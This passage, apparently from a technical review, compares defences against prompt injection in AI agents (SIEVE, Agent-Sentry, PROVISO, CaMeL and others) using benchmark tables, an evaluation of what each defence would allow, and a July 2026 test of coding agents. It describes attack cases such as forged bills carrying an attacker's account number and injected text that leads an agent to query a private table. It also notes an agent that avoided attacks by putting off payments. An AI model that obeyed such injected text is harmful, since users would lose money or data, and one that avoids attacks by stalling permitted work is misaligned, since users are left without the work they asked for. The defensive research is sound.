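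*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a similar task. A landlord's notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL denied the correct change. Progent, which has a model write permission rules for each task, allowed it but would also have allowed changes to 0 or 12,000. Permission Assistant, a model that judges one call at a time, allowed only the correct amount.

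SIEVE, a defence by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, also plans from the request before reading outside data, but it lets the agent depart from the plan if a further check approves. For each argument, the plan records where the value should come from:

- a *literal* is in the request itself, such as "$50"
- a *field* must match a named field in the result of a particular earlier step
- an *output* comes from an earlier result, but the plan can't say in advance which part

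If the bill were a structured record with a field for the payee's account, ordinary code could check the payment. In a free-text file the account number is only an "output", so SIEVE refers the payment to a model and computes a score:

S = 0.1 S<sub>relevance</sub> + 0.7 S<sub>necessity</sub> + 0.1 S<sub>source</sub> + 0.1 (1 − S<sub>risk</sub>)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The model judges only necessity (whether the task requires the action). SIEVE approves the action if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user. Money transfers have the maximum risk of 1, so the last term is zero. In a made-up example where relevance is 0.8 and the source scores 0.5, SIEVE approves a transfer without asking the user only if the model rates necessity at about 0.96 or higher. The source can change the total by at most 0.1, so the decision depends mostly on a model that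 reads the outside text.

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, discuss almost the same request. Their defence learns from earlier runs which patterns of tool calls and data sources are normal, and decides in three layers:

1. A classifier looks at the order of the calls and the source of each argument, but doesn't interpret the outside text.
2. If the classifier is unsure, the defence looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It also checks that they come from a trusted source.
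3. If that doesn't settle the question, a judge reads the request, the proposed call and a short excerpt from the file.

A new account number in a file reaches the third layer, where the judge should allow the payment if the number is part of the bill and block it if the number comes from a passage that gives the agent orders. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this won't reliably catch a forged bill that looks genuine and contains the attacker's account number.

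*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stricter principle that trusted text must authorise the operation and its target, while outside text may supply other details. If a user asks to pay an invoice to account B and the invoice says account C, the principle rules out paying C. Applied strictly, it would also forbid "pay the bill in this file", since no trusted text names an account. PROVISO trains a small neural network to choose between two actions, telling it which text is trusted, rather than enforcing the principle as a rule. In tests against prompt injection, the network chose between two complete attempts at the task, both run beforehand in copies of the environment. This is practical only where software can copy the environment.

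A forged bill defeats all of these defences if the file is the only evidence. Liang and colleagues found that in all 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE on one benchmark, the user had asked the agent to follow an outside source and the attacker had completely replaced the genuine content. Asking the user may not help, because the user may not know the right account number.

The system therefore needs evidence that the attacker can't change, such as a list of known payees or the account used for last month's bill. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adapts this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its system accepts an outside value only after checking it against trusted evidence. The user can help by putting more detail in the request. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended model in banking tasks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the request was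 fully specified, but 66.7% when it left the choice of action open.

### Attack success and task completion

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the usual benchmark for these defences. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated banking, travel, email and messaging applications. It checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. AgentLure is harder because the agent has to work out what to do from outside content.

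The table compares SIEVE and PROVISO with other defences. The two papers used different models for the agent. MELON repeats a run with the user's request hidden, to check whether outside text alone produces the same tool calls. SecAlign trains the model to resist injected instructions, and IPIGuard fixes a plan in advance.

| Benchmark and source | Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
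|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, Liang and colleagues | None | 12.0% | 89.7% | 81.7% |
| | MELON | 0.2% | 72.2% | 43.8% |
| | SIEVE | 0.3% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| AgentDojo, Yan and colleagues | SecAlign | 3.5% | 88.7% | 83.4% |
| | PROVISO | 0.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| AgentLure, Liang and colleagues | None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| | IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| | SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

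Blocking an attack keeps the user safe, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out the user's request. On AgentDojo, MELON and SIEVE both stopped nearly all attacks, but SIEVE completed about twice as many tasks under attack. On AgentLure, SIEVE cut attack success from 33.1% to 5.9% without raising the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed. In at least half of the attacked runs, neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted.

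An agent can also resist attacks by doing less. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo with the default prompt. But it often put off payments when the request lacked details, so the researchers told it not to ask for clarification. A real user may want the agent to delay an unclear payment, but the benchmark would count the task as incomplete.

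AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, has longer tasks in which the agent must plan as it goes and outside text may contain helpful instructions. This is difficult for CaMeL, which plans before it has read anything, and Sequeira and Iqbal cite a result of 0% task completion. They also compared defences on AgentDojo and AgentDyn together:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed or completed |
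|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on the runs used to build it | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's headline result comes from the bottom row. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that the comparison is fair because the other two defences also use policies written with knowledge of the environment, but the row above better indicates performance on unfamiliar requests. Both Agent-Sentry rows use its rule-based version. With a trained classifier in the first layer, Agent-Sentry allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs from these benchmarks.

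CaMeL's 31.0% isn't fully comparable with Agent-Sentry's figures, because CaMeL had to carry out the tasks itself, while Agent-Sentry judged recordings of runs in which the agent had already succeeded. The 31.0% is also an average over seven agents, three of them from AgentDyn. If CaMeL again completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, it averaged 54% on the other four agents. On AgentDojo alone, Sharma and colleagues measured 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 86.6% without CaMeL. How much planning in advance reduces task completion therefore depends heavily on the tasks and the model.

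Filters that look for hostile text can also reduce how many ordinary tasks are completed. In *AutoDojo*, a fixed set of attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without a filter. One filter reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed attacks do.

### What a defence would have allowed

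A defence can get a perfect score simply because the agent ignored the hostile text and never proposed the attacker's action. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to measure the defence separately from the agent. Ajar follows AgentDojo's correct solution to each task. At various points, it also presents the defence with tool calls that the task doesn't need, including the ones attackers want. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defence's decisions. AC4A is another system in which a model writes access rules for each task.

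| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks whose calls it would allow | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
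| Baseline: allow the tools each task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | not measured |

Auto mode interfered little with ordinary tasks, but it allowed far more than the other four defences and only slightly less than the baseline. The comparison may be unfair to it, since its makers designed it for coding and the tasks involve banking, travel and office work. The researchers also had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and it didn't always do so.

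The other four mostly differ too little to rank by how many unneeded calls they allow. Ajar's own rules also supplied 73% of the labels, while AgentDojo's checks confirmed the rest. Still, the results show that the number of tasks lost to a defence is a poor guide to how many unneeded calls it allows. Progent and AC4A allowed similar shares of these calls, but Progent did not reduce task completion, while AC4A lowered it by 35 points.

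### The July 2026 test of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection in July 2026. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

| Model | With approval checker | Without approval checks |
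|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zeros are good news for users of these Claude models, but they are weak evidence that auto mode stopped attacks. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, only about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so auto mode had almost none to prevent. Auto mode also scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent, so the approval checker isn't its only protection.

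OpenAI's higher rates are better evidence of what an approval checker can do. Turning on its Auto-review checker cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version, which could perform differently.

Trajectory Labs fixed the attacks in advance, after optimising them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Running each scenario ten times adds less information than ten new scenarios would. If the 72 scenarios are a random sample of possible ones, attacks could work in about 4% of all such scenarios and still have had no successes in this test. Anthropic published no task-completion rates for this test, so the results don't show how often the agents did what the user asked.

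### Database permissions as a backstop

A database can enforce limits on a generated query no matter why the model wrote it. With *read-only rights*, a login can read certain tables but can't add, change or delete rows. If a model uses that login to run a query that deletes all invoices, the database returns an error. This works even if nobody detects the hostile text or judges the query.

*Row-level permissions* also limit which rows a login can read. Suppose a manager may see only the invoices assigned to that manager. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can turn on row security for the table and add this policy:

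`CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices FOR SELECT USING (manager = current_user);`

If the model then writes `SELECT * FROM invoices`, the database returns only that manager's invoices. Let D<sub>u</sub> be the part of the database D that user u may read. Any query Q the model writes returns Q(D<sub>u</sub>) instead of Q(D). Changing the hidden rows therefore can't change the result, although indirect signals such as timing may still reveal something about them. This resembles CaMeL's noninterference guarantee, which protects the plan from hostile data, but here the guarantee protects hidden data from the query.

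The guarantee depends on how administrators set up the connection. The query has to run under a login with only the user's rights, and the generated SQL must not be able to switch to a more powerful one. Many applications connect through one shared account, so the database can't distinguish between users. In PostgreSQL, superusers bypass row policies, and so do table owners by default. Even a query that only reads can call a stored function that changes data with the function author's rights, so administrators need to restrict those functions too.

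Permissions on a database don't control what an agent does elsewhere. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the hostile text was in a database the agent was allowed to read, and the harm came from a separate tool for sending messages. They also tested a known attack in which text in public data leads an agent to query a private table. CaMeL stopped this attack in all five trials without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Removing the login's right to read the private table would also stop that query, whichever model wrote it, but this works only if the user's tasks never need the table.

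Permissions also don't make a query faithful. A query that lists paid invoices when the manager asked for unpaid ones breaks no access rule. Row-level permissions can make a faithful query misleading. If the manager asks for the company's total unpaid invoices, the database adds up only the manager's own and reports no error. An application can avoid this by stating which rows the total covers.
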